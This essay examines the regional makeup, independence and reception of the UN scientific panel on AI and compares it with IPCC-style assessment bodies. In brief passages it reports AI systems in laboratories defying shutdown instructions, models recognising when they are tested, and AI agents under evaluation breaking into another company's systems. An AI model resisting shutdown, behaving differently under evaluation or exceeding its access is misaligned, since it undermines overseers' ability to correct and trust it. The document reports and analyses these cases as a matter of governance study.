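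Negotiators changed these terms several times. A June 2025 draft from the UN (2025) included the limit on nationality and the reference to governments' nominations, but its criteria didn't mention developing countries. The UN's July draft added developing countries and dropped the other two, and the final text has all three. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains part of the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and guiding the panel. Northern governments strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

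### Nationality and place of work

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page gives one nationality for each member and, in most cases, an employer. It lists 37 nationalities for the 40 members, with two members each under China, Germany and the United States. Sorting them by the UN's regional groups gives these totals:

| UN regional group | Members by nationality | Of these, working in a Western Europe and Others country |
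|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 4 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 1 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 1 |
| Western Europe and Others | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 22 |

Western Europe and Others includes the United States, Canada, Australia and Israel, and also Türkiye, which votes with the group in UN elections. The page does not make clear where a few members from other regions work, so 22 is a minimum.

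This group has 38 per cent of the seats by nationality and at least 55 per cent by place of work, although it contains only about 30 of the UN's 193 member states. Half of the African members work at universities in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States. They may still know their home regions well. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg who co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

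The limit on nationality also does little to restrict the role of American institutions. The page lists only two members under the United States, but seven work there. An eighth, the panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa of the Philippines, is a professor at Columbia University and a co-founder of the news site Rappler. The limit on affiliation has more effect on universities, since Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the maximum allowed.

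Among the IPCC's AR7 authors, the South's share is eight percentage points lower when counted by institution than by citizenship. On the UN panel, six of the 40 members, or 15 per cent, are from the South but work in the North. The comparison is rough because each panel member accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

Counting members by nationality or by the country they work in does not show who employs them. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian working in Kenya, would count as African either way, but the laboratory he leads there belongs to Microsoft.

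### The vote in the General Assembly

The General Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but when it appointed the members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The appointments passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. UNRIC, a UN information centre, summarises the speeches in *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

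The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The delegate objected to the UN assessing AI at all, so having Americans among the panel's 40 members could not have answered the objection.

Uruguay replied on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. It said the group had consistently called for developing countries to be fairly included in decisions about AI, and regretted that anyone had asked for a vote. Mexico praised the balance of regions, disciplines and levels of technological development. China and Iran wanted the panel to reflect the needs of developing countries. Britain said that governments would use the reports only if they trusted the panel's independence, and asked the members to publish rules for writing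 reports and handling disagreements.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian institutions, including a role managing a leading state-owned bank. The panel's only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank.

This vote gives little support to Bert Bolin's argument that countries distrust assessments in which they are not represented. The panel lists only 37 nationalities, so at least 81 of the 117 governments that voted in favour had nobody listed from their country. Those governments may have cared more that their region had members, or may just have wanted the UN to have such a panel. Approving a list of names is also much easier than accepting an unwelcome finding.

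### What the UN panel published

The members first met on 3 March and published their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after three days together in Madrid and more than 60 online meetings. Three editors at the United Nations University and nine rapporteurs from UN agencies helped them. Governments did not approve the text, and the panel says the UN did not either. The members describe it as a broad consensus and note that none of them necessarily endorses every point.

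The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than the means of managing them, which could lead to catastrophe. It reports that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that there is no reliable way to control highly autonomous systems. It also covers cyberattacks, deepfakes, harm to children and chatbots that encourage users' suicidal thoughts.

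Much of the panel's report is about inequality between countries. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. The two countries produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models that one index counted in 2025. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the technical staff to assess the most capable models. The panel cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

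The panel argues that a country can have access to AI and still have no influence over how companies develop it. Yamineva makes a similar distinction between access and active participation in the IPCC. A health ministry might use a foreign chatbot every day without being able to inspect it, correct it or stop its owner from withdrawing it.

Language is the most concrete example. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but companies train and test their models for only a small fraction of them. Models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data. In Tigrinya, which several million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

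The publications of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are also less accessible in some languages. The page for its *Preliminary Report* offers the executive summary in the UN's six official languages, but the full text only in English and French. The panel's next annual report is due for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

### How people received it

News organisations and advocates interested in developing countries highlighted the findings on inequality. *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment*, by the Nigerian group Media Rights Agenda, began with the warning that countries would not share AI's benefits equally unless governments invested in infrastructure and skills. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) emphasised that governments without scientific evidence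 would fall further behind.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argued that the panel criticised the concentration of AI in a few companies but recommended wider adoption, which would make more countries depend on those companies. A Kenyan-owned data centre in Nairobi, for example, might still run on American chips, cloud services and models. The panel acknowledged this danger and suggested that countries pool their resources, but McNeil doubted that a fund relying on contributions from large technology companies would end countries' dependence on them.

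In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that the panel's definition of AI describes systems that perceive, learn and act but does not mention the people who build them. This omission could make it easier for companies to avoid blame, though elsewhere the panel does attribute harm to design and deployment decisions.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) asked why the panel had emphasized the most advanced AI and catastrophe so heavily and given less attention to the inequalities of existing systems. They noted that these priorities matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members.

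The report only partly supports this complaint. Three of its eight main findings are about the concentration of AI and unequal capacity, and one is about autonomous AI agents. The panel's publicity fits the complaint better, since its web page calls the gap between safeguards and capabilities the central warning.

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among possible subjects for its thematic briefs, which are shorter papers on a single subject. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced in September that the first brief was about humans losing control of AI, which is one of Bengio's main concerns. But the panel had a good reason to choose this subject. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another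 AI company. A panel with different co-chairs might well have examined the same incident.

McNeil works in Canada, and Tucker and colleagues work in Sweden. Their criticisms may be right, but they don't show how officials in Senegal or Bangladesh judged the report.

### Writers and advisers on the International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lists the original advisory panel, which had nominees from the UN, the European Union and the 30 nations invited to the summit. The nominees were to advise the chair on the content and promote the findings at home.

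The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), appeared in February 2026. According to the report, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts, led by Bengio as chair, had full discretion over the content. The published version lists Bengio and 91 other authors.

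| | UN Scientific Panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing people | They can nominate candidates, and they vote on the final list | Each of 29 governments nominates one adviser |
| Who decides the content | The 40 members | The chair and the independent experts |
| Limit by country | Two members of any nationality | One adviser for each nominating government |
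| Line-by-line approval by governments | No | No |

More than 160 UN member states have no adviser on the International AI Safety Report. Advisers from the other states can comment, but the writers don't have to act on their comments. For example, if Brazil's adviser said that a chapter on job losses ignored informal workers, the writers could leave the chapter unchanged.

For this reason, the number of countries on the advisory panel is a poor measure of the geographic spread of the report's writers. It measures what Yamineva calls access, and probably a weaker form of access than IPCC lead authors have. A fair comparison with the UN panel would count the countries where the Safety Report's writers work and leave out the advisers.

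According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), Australia's adviser to the report came from its national science agency, CSIRO, and its other contributors from civil society and industry. CSIRO also employs the Australian on the UN panel, Qinghua Lu. A government with few AI specialists may end up drawing its experts for both the report and the panel from one institution.

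Neither report goes through line-by-line approval, so smaller countries can't insist on a caveat as they can at the IPCC. The UN panel's members might raise such points, but they serve in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of their governments.

### Expertise and independence

The UN chose the panel's 40 members from 2,600 applications, so it could easily consider region without appointing anyone unqualified. Balancing expertise with independence is harder, because much of the knowledge about the most advanced AI is inside companies. The panel reports that private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and that outside experts mostly see the safety data that developers choose to share. A panel that excluded everyone with ties to industry would be more independent but would know less about these systems.

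The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry, and a separate council would relay companies' views. The UN instead let company employees be full members. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, and doubts that the panel can be free of those companies' influence.

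Tucker and colleagues had a broader complaint about the panel's independence. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund), but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, but the report didn't include their declarations. Tucker and colleagues said these gaps were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but they wanted it to publish the declarations, set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest and explain how it settles disagreements. They were not hostile to the idea of a panel, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

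*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Regional balance does not prevent such conflicts, because a foundation in California can fund researchers in any country. Members at poorly funded universities may even find it harder to turn the money down.

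Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments would filter the panel's findings, as they do the IPCC's summaries. The panel's *FAQ* states that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Staff could still have some influence. According to Oweke, governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, preferring to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. The head of that office coordinates the secretariat anyway, though the three editors answer to the panel on substance.

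### Whether balance changed the content

The UN panel wrote far more about languages, farming and national capacity than one would expect in a report on AI safety. This may be due to its mandate rather than its membership. The General Assembly had asked it to cover the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as the risks, while the Safety Report has a narrower subject. Forty experts from Europe and North America with the same instructions would probably have written about unequal access too.

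The two reports are also not independent. Bengio is involved in both, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the Safety Report, including for the dilemma that by the time governments have good evidence about AI, it may be too late to act on it. The UN panel's agreement with the Safety Report therefore adds less support than it seems to.

The references give some clues about what members contributed. The panel's passages on language cite a study by panel member Anna Korhonen and colleagues, and another by Tuka Alhanai and colleagues on improving AI models for African languages. Korhonen is a Finn at Cambridge, and Alhanai is an Emirati in Abu Dhabi. Their expertise probably affected the text, but nobody would have predicted this from a count of African members. The study behind the Tigrinya example came from a major international conference, so any specialist in machine translation could have found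 it.

Members may also have drawn attention to work from their own countries or employers. A passage on open models around the world names Sberbank's GigaChat, and readers can't tell whether Neznamov suggested it. The passage also names models from Meta and Google, which employ two other members, but almost any such list would include those.

A balanced panel missed at least one mistake it might have been expected to catch. The executive summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, without naming a country. The economy chapter gives what seems to be the same statistic as roughly 60 per cent, compared with 1940, and for the United States only. The same chapter warns that most research on AI and work comes from rich countries and may not apply elsewhere. The most likely cause is haste, since the members had about three months and planned to consult outside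 experts more widely later.

The panel also acknowledges that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking places. Choosing different members could not have changed that by July.

Tucker and colleagues have asked the panel to publish meeting summaries and its responses to experts. If the panel does so for the 2027 report, researchers could check whether members from Africa or Latin America raised points that nobody else did, and how many of those points made it into the report. They could also compare how the two bodies treat a subject they both cover, such as AI models that anyone can download. The UN panel says these models let a country keep sensitive data at home and no foreign company can withdraw them, but also that their makers can't stop people from misusing them.

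## Which practices could carry over to existential-risk and AI assessment

The UN's AI panel is one of several bodies whose designers drew on the IPCC. Governments set up a similar body for biodiversity in 2012 and another for chemicals and waste in 2025, and four international organisations launched one for drug-resistant infections in December 2026. Each kept some of the IPCC's practices and changed others, which gives some idea of how well those practices work outside climate science.

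### The biodiversity panel

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) had 147 members by 2025 (IPBES, *Invitation to outstanding early-career individuals*, 2025). *Engaging diverse experts in a global environmental assessment* (Timpte, Montana and colleagues, 2018) describes how IPBES's founders modelled it on the IPCC but wanted a wider mix of regions, disciplines and kinds of knowledge from the start.

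The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, a group of 25 scientists, chooses who writes IPBES assessments. Each of the UN's five regions has five seats on the panel. Before the first election, IPBES asked each region to agree on its five nominees, according to IISD (2012), a Canadian think tank.

This quota covers the people who choose the authors, but not the authors themselves. IPBES's *Review of the nomination and selection processes* (2022) gives the regional shares for its first decade:

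| UN region | Share of 6,070 nominations | Share of 1,480 experts selected |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and Others | 39% | 38% |
| Asia-Pacific | 20% | 20% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 17% | 18% |
| Africa | 17% | 15% |
| Eastern Europe | 7% | 9% |

Four fifths of the selection panel came from outside the Western Europe and Others group, yet the panel chose almost exactly the mix of regions that governments and organisations had nominated. Africa's share of the selected experts was slightly lower than its share of nominations, whereas African nominees to the IPCC are more likely than most to be selected. The panel could choose only from the nominees, and experts could not nominate themselves. Since 2016 it has had a formal procedure for asking governments for more names when a team lacks experts from a region or discipline, and by mid-2022 it had added 334 experts this way.

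A geographically diverse team can still rely mostly on sources from a few regions and in one language. *Geographic and epistemic pluralism in the sources of evidence* (Guibrunet, González-Jiménez et al., 2024) examined an IPBES assessment of how people value nature. The assessment's experts were citizens of 47 countries and spoke 51 languages. In a sample of 1,682 cited documents, about three quarters had a first author working in Western Europe, North America or a similar country, and 96 per cent were in English. Hindi, Swahili and most of the experts' other languages did not appear.

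The way authors searched made some difference. Only 5 per cent of all documents were about Latin America, compared with 12 per cent of those from invited contributions. Authors interested in "good living" also searched for *buen vivir*, *ubuntu* and more than twenty related terms, and so found work in Spanish, Portuguese and French. Guibrunet and colleagues all took part in the assessment and had no less diverse team to compare it with, so the literature might have been even narrower without these efforts. Their results are still a warning for existential-risk research, because both counts of that field began with two English phrases.

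IPBES also has fellows, early-career researchers who help write a chapter, attend author meetings and have a senior author as a mentor. According to Timpte and colleagues, it started the scheme especially for young scientists from outside Western Europe and similar countries. IPBES does not pay fellows for their work, though it covers travel for those from developing countries. Their employers let them spend up to 15 per cent of their working time on it. Fellows can reach senior positions, though one case doesn't show how often they do. Tuyeni Mwampamba, a Tanzanian on the list of fellows, was also a coordinating lead author of the assessment that Guibrunet and colleagues studied.

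### The chemicals panel

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution in June 2025, after three years of negotiation. Unlike the IPCC, the panel is also responsible for building scientific capacity. Down To Earth's *UN countries form global science panel on chemical pollution* describes this as strengthening scientists, policymakers and institutions, particularly in developing countries.

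The panel's first plenary, in Geneva in February 2026, did not reach this work. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026), 127 member governments attended. They elected a Chilean chair and most of a Bureau, but agreed on only 12 of the 50 rules of procedure, and without rules they could not adopt an agenda. They also did not choose a home for the secretariat or set up a trust fund. On the last day the chair proposed a single paragraph that would only have created the fund. Russia, Saudi Arabia and India rejected it because it would have relied on another UN body's rules.

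The panel's duty to build capacity doesn't help a chemist in Lusaka until someone can pay for her travel. Its founders had copied the IPCC's plenary and its consensus rule for substantive decisions, and governments were using both to argue before any scientist had started writing.

### The panel on antimicrobial resistance

Antimicrobial resistance is the ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive the medicines meant to kill them. According to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Background and Rationale*, an inter-agency group recommended an independent panel on it in 2019, and governments asked for one in 2024. The UN's food, environment and health agencies and the World Organisation for Animal Health founded the panel. In *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)* (2025), the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries,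 gave the planned launch date as 10 December 2025 and advised starting small. The panel launched almost a year later, in Abuja.

allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that the panel will recruit 30 experts through an open call, taking account of expertise, region, gender and sector. They will serve as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. The secretariat will be in Nairobi, and its hosts hope to hold the first plenary in 2027.

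Governments have a smaller part in this design than in the IPCC. Global Strategy Lab (2025), a research group in Toronto, noted that a late-2025 draft made the expert committee the decision-making body and involved governments less directly than an earlier version. *Give evidence real power*, by ReAct, a network that campaigns on antibiotic resistance, advised strongly against letting governments "approve" the panel's products, because approval would require full consensus. It also recommended that the founding document spell out the rules on regional balance.

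### Advice from people who know the IPCC

Hughes and colleagues conducted their study to help design this panel. They invited 28 people who had worked in the IPCC or studied it, seeking a range of regions, roles and periods, and 14 took part in roundtables or interviews. Hughes also drew on her own research since 2008, including more than 40 interviews and observation of government meetings. The team presented its findings at a workshop in Lagos in April 2025 and revised them afterwards. The study therefore has good evidence about what went wrong in the IPCC, but it could not test whether the same remedies would work for another subject.

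Hughes and colleagues recommend deciding who will use the reports before copying the IPCC's structure. Governments have a large role in the IPCC because they are its main users. If the main users of a report on resistance were hospitals and farmers, the panel might not need to be intergovernmental.

They also point out that the choice of parent organisation affects which ministry deals with the panel, and so who hears about its calls for experts. A telecommunications ministry might deal with an AI panel, for example, but have no contact with the engineers who run the power grid. Most governments have no obvious ministry for existential risk as a whole.

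To help poorer countries take part, Hughes and colleagues suggest a travel fund, regional seats in the leadership, paid assistants for chapter teams, and training. The IPCC's secretariat now briefs delegates before plenary sessions, and a new panel could do this from its first meeting. Above all, they want a panel to regularly ask participants what is stopping them from contributing and to change its practices in response. Asking costs little and doesn't depend on the subject being assessed.

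### How existential risk and AI differ from climate change

Existential-risk research has a small literature. Jehn and colleagues found around 150 documents a year, up from about ten in 2010, whereas the IPBES assessment of nature's values alone cited more than 13,000 sources. A single team could read nearly everything that uses the field's vocabulary, but it would have more trouble finding useful work on crops, epidemics and power grids by people who have never heard of the field.

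Researchers also have few past events to study. Agronomists can measure how hot summers have affected wheat in many countries and years, but modern farming has never gone through a nuclear winter. Jehn and colleagues describe COVID-19, which killed well under 1 per cent of humanity, as one of the closest events to a global catastrophe in recent history.

AI has plenty of literature, but much of the most important evidence is inside companies. AI also changes much faster than the climate. According to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, the UN panel reported that the length of the tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, the increase over any period would be

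growth = 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

Over the 33 months that the IPCC's physical science authors are due to have, the tasks AI agents can complete would become 26 to 300 times as long. Over one year, they would become three to eight times as long, so even an annual report would be out of date in places when it appeared.

Some evidence about engineered pandemics and cyberattacks is too dangerous to publish, such as instructions for making a virus spread more easily or lists of unpatched software flaws. A panel could put this material in a confidential annex, but governments and companies would probably show it only to people they had vetted, most of them from a few allied countries. Even if the panel had members from every region, half of them might not be allowed to see the evidence behind its main conclusion.

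Finally, the IPCC's reports inform negotiations under a climate treaty that nearly every government has joined. AI has no comparable global treaty, and existential risk has only separate agreements on particular dangers, such as biological weapons. Fewer officials therefore have to read an assessment of these risks, but officials also have less reason to dispute its wording.

### Choosing the people

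Any panel that appoints its members can balance its membership by region, but the selection criteria matter because the literature on existential risk is small. A panel that required publications using the term "existential risk" would find very few candidates in Africa or South America. It would find many more if it looked for people who understand food reserves, disease surveillance or electricity supply, though it might have to explain to some of them why their work is relevant.

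IPBES's experience suggests focusing on nominations, since regional quotas for the people who select authors did little to change the mix of authors. An open call like the UN's lets candidates apply without waiting for an inactive ministry to nominate them. A procedure for filling gaps is also worth copying, because the first list of candidates will nearly always have some.

Equal seats for each region are harder to justify. Under IPBES's rule, Eastern Europe has as many seats as Asia-Pacific, despite its far smaller population. A limit on the number of members from any one country, as on the UN's AI panel, prevents a single country from dominating without treating the regions as equal in size. But the limit should apply to the country where members work as well as their nationality.

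Another IPBES rule could help reduce company influence. It limits experts nominated by organisations other than governments to 20 per cent of an assessment team, although Timpte and colleagues found that the first expert groups often exceeded this limit. An AI panel could set a similar limit on people who work for AI companies. The panel would still benefit from their knowledge, and a fixed number would be easier to check than a general promise of independence.

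Pairing a chair from a developed country with one from a developing country would be easy. The International AI Safety Report has a single chair, and its organisers could appoint a second without changing anything else. However, the IPCC's experience with support units suggests that the chair whose institution employs the staff will have more influence. In AI, a chair with better contacts at the leading companies would have a similar advantage. Both chairs would need their own staff and access to the same confidential material.

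### Travel money and early-career posts

Paying for travel is straightforward for a panel of 40 people who meet mostly online, and IPBES has a clear rule about who should pay for themselves. It gives no travel money to expert panel members from developed countries, and it applies this to anyone who is a national or resident of an EU country or was nominated by one (IPBES, 2025). A Kenyan professor living in the Netherlands would therefore get no travel money. In 2025, the IPCC was still discussing whether to go by citizenship or residence.

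For AI, though, travel is a small part of what participation requires. Frequent reports take more of an expert's time, and assessing claims about a model may require running it. Access to models and computing power is as important for this work as journal subscriptions are for an IPCC author. Few universities in poor countries can afford much computing power or model access. If a fund paid only for travel, members from those universities would have to judge other people's experiments without being able to repeat them.

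Early-career posts should carry over best, because they add to the research as well as to the number of candidates. In a field that produces about 150 documents a year, ten fellows who each published one paper a year would increase output by nearly 7 per cent, whereas ten more papers would make no visible difference to climate science. The fellows could also study places that the field has ignored.

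The posts should be paid. IPBES relies on employers to release its fellows, which works for people who already have secure jobs. A young researcher in Nairobi without a secure job may have to choose between an unpaid fellowship and a job at a company. The IPCC's new chapter scientists receive stipends, so their scheme is probably the better one to copy. The employer should also be in the region where possible, because a fellow who moves to Cambridge can easily end up staying there for their career.

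### Regional networks and local records

Regional networks need neither a treaty nor government approval, so several of the obstacles to a global panel hardly affect them. They can also do useful research without confidential evidence. A group in West Africa could, for example, test whether a publicly available model gives safe medical advice in Hausa, or study how districts coped when Ebola closed their clinics. LA RED's history suggests that networks are most influential when they develop a concept or method that others can use.

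The main weakness of these networks is funding. Existential-risk research already depends on a few foundations, so a new network would probably have the same donors as the institutes it was meant to balance. Small grants from several funders would leave the network freer to choose its subjects than one large grant would, though they would take more time to manage.

DesInventar's method of recording small losses could also work for AI. Each entry might give the place, the date, the system involved and the harm, however small. The records could then include a prescription mistranslated by an AI system in a rural clinic, which a global list of AI disasters would leave out. If clinics in several districts reported the same mistake, researchers could find a pattern that no single clinic could see.

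Such records have serious limits. People often don't know that an AI system contributed to a failure, and a company may have replaced the model before anybody analyses the reports. Like DesInventar, the records would also be little help with the rarest catastrophes, such as a much more capable system escaping human control. They are more useful for finding places that have no backup when a system fails.

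### An illustration with two catastrophes

Jehn and colleagues note that some researchers want their field to follow disaster science and divide risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. The table below illustrates this approach with two imagined catastrophes. In the first, a volcanic eruption or nuclear war blocks sunlight and cuts food production around the world. In the second, attackers use AI to help plan and run an attack on electricity and water systems in many countries.

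| | Loss of food production | AI-enabled attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | How much sunlight is lost, and for how long. Climate modellers, volcanologists and military planners know most. | What AI systems can do and which flaws they could use. AI companies, security agencies and a few testing institutes know most. |
| Exposure | Which crops would fail and which countries import them. Crop scientists and trade statisticians know most. | Which plants use the affected equipment. Utilities and manufacturers know most. |
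| Vulnerability | Which families could not afford food, and how much is in store. Local traders, aid workers and survey teams know most. | How long a hospital or waterworks could run without power. Its own engineers and nurses know most. |
| Response | What farmers could plant instead, and whether exporters would close their borders. Farmers and agriculture ministries know most. | Who could run the system by hand and restart it. Operators and emergency crews know most. |

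In both cases, knowledge of the hazard is concentrated in a few countries. This is especially true of the AI attack, where much of that knowledge is also secret. People in thousands of places know about vulnerability and response, and much of what they know has never appeared in a journal.

Suppose the eruption cuts every country's harvest by 20 per cent, and one country normally grows 50 of every 100 tonnes of grain it eats and imports the rest. If its imports also fall by 20 per cent, the country has 80 tonnes left. If exporters keep their grain at home, it has only the 40 tonnes it grew, so the same loss of sunlight causes a shortage of 60 tonnes instead of 20. A climate model can't predict which will happen, but somebody who has watched a neighbouring government ban exports during a food crisis may have a good idea.

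Suppose the attack cuts power to two cities for five days, and one city's main hospital has a week of generator fuel while the other's has only a day. Countries with frequent blackouts may have an advantage because their hospital staff are used to working with generators and paper records. A team made up only of AI specialists would probably overlook these differences.

An assessment could choose hazard authors mainly for their specialist knowledge and access to evidence, and focus its efforts to broaden regional representation on the chapters about vulnerability and response. This would avoid much of the conflict between expertise and balance. But hazard authors usually choose the scenario for everyone else, as modellers in rich countries do for Working Group III, so at least some regional experts should help draft the outline.

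The division is also less useful for the most extreme risks. Local differences in fuel and food would not matter if a hostile superintelligent system could kill everyone regardless of what people did, though they would matter a great deal in any catastrophe with survivors and in any attack that people had time to resist.

### The case against an IPCC for AI

In a 2023 *Nature* article, Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues called for an IPCC-like body on digital technology. There are good reasons to think this is the wrong model for AI, and they would still apply if the body were regionally balanced.

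Summarising published research works well when thousands of independent scientists study a subject and share their data. When companies hold the crucial evidence, the world may need a summary less than it needs an organisation that can test models, investigate accidents and demand records, as nuclear inspectors and air-crash investigators do. A panel of unpaid professors has no power to do any of this, however well its members represent the world.

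The IPCC model is also slow. According to Oweke, even an IPBES assessment takes around three years, about half as long as an IPCC cycle. Founding the chemicals panel took three years, and its first meeting ended without adopting any rules. If AI agents' abilities double two or three times a year, governments that waited for such a body would have to make decisions before it could advise them.

Government approval of assessment reports would be worse for AI than it is for climate change. The United States and China dominate AI computing, and they are the countries that developing nations would most want to hold to account. Under a consensus rule, either could veto any sentence about its own companies.

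Consensus may also be a poor way to assess extreme risks. Hughes and colleagues cite research on whether climate scientists err "on the side of least drama". A cautious middle estimate can be reasonable for next century's rainfall. But if half of a panel thinks a disaster is nearly impossible and the other half thinks it quite likely, a sentence they can all accept will hide their disagreement, which is what readers most need to know. It would be more honest to report both estimates, with the reasons for each.

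Bremer and Wagner argue in *A Model at its Limits* that the IPCC itself may face an identity crisis after some 35 years as a model for science-led environmental governance. Its member governments still can't agree when to publish the next reports.

Oweke makes the best case for some of the IPCC's practices. The IPCC's long cycles leave time for several rounds of review, whereas the UN's AI panel can issue thematic briefs that receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Plenaries set the IPCC's and IPBES's rules on conflicts of interest, evidence and decision-making. On the AI panel, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write such rules themselves, with little guidance from governments. The members also have to produce a report every year, so the process is still being designed while they use it.

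Governments can also learn from reviewing drafts. One participant in the study by Hughes and colleagues said that commenting on drafts builds a government's competence and sense of ownership. That could be especially valuable for ministries without AI specialists. Salvaggio points out that the UN panel's account may become the only frame of reference for countries that do no AI research. Those countries have the most to gain from a careful process because they have no other experts to catch the panel's mistakes.

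These arguments support review and clear rules, but not line-by-line approval or a seven-year cycle. An annual report could give governments one eight-week period to comment and let its authors decide the final text. India wanted the same length for IPCC reviews, and it would take up about 15 per cent of the year. Governments with few AI staff would need help to comment, or most comments would come from governments with many AI staff.

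The case for inspectors is harder to answer, because changing a panel's membership would not give it the power to enter a laboratory. But inspectors would mostly learn about the hazard. They could establish that a model can attack a water system without knowing how long a particular city could manage without water. Governments could have both bodies. A small group on the assessment panel, with access to the inspectors' findings, could then update the chapters on AI capabilities every few months. Larger regional teams could take two or three years over the chapters on hospitals, food and power, because those systems change more slowly.
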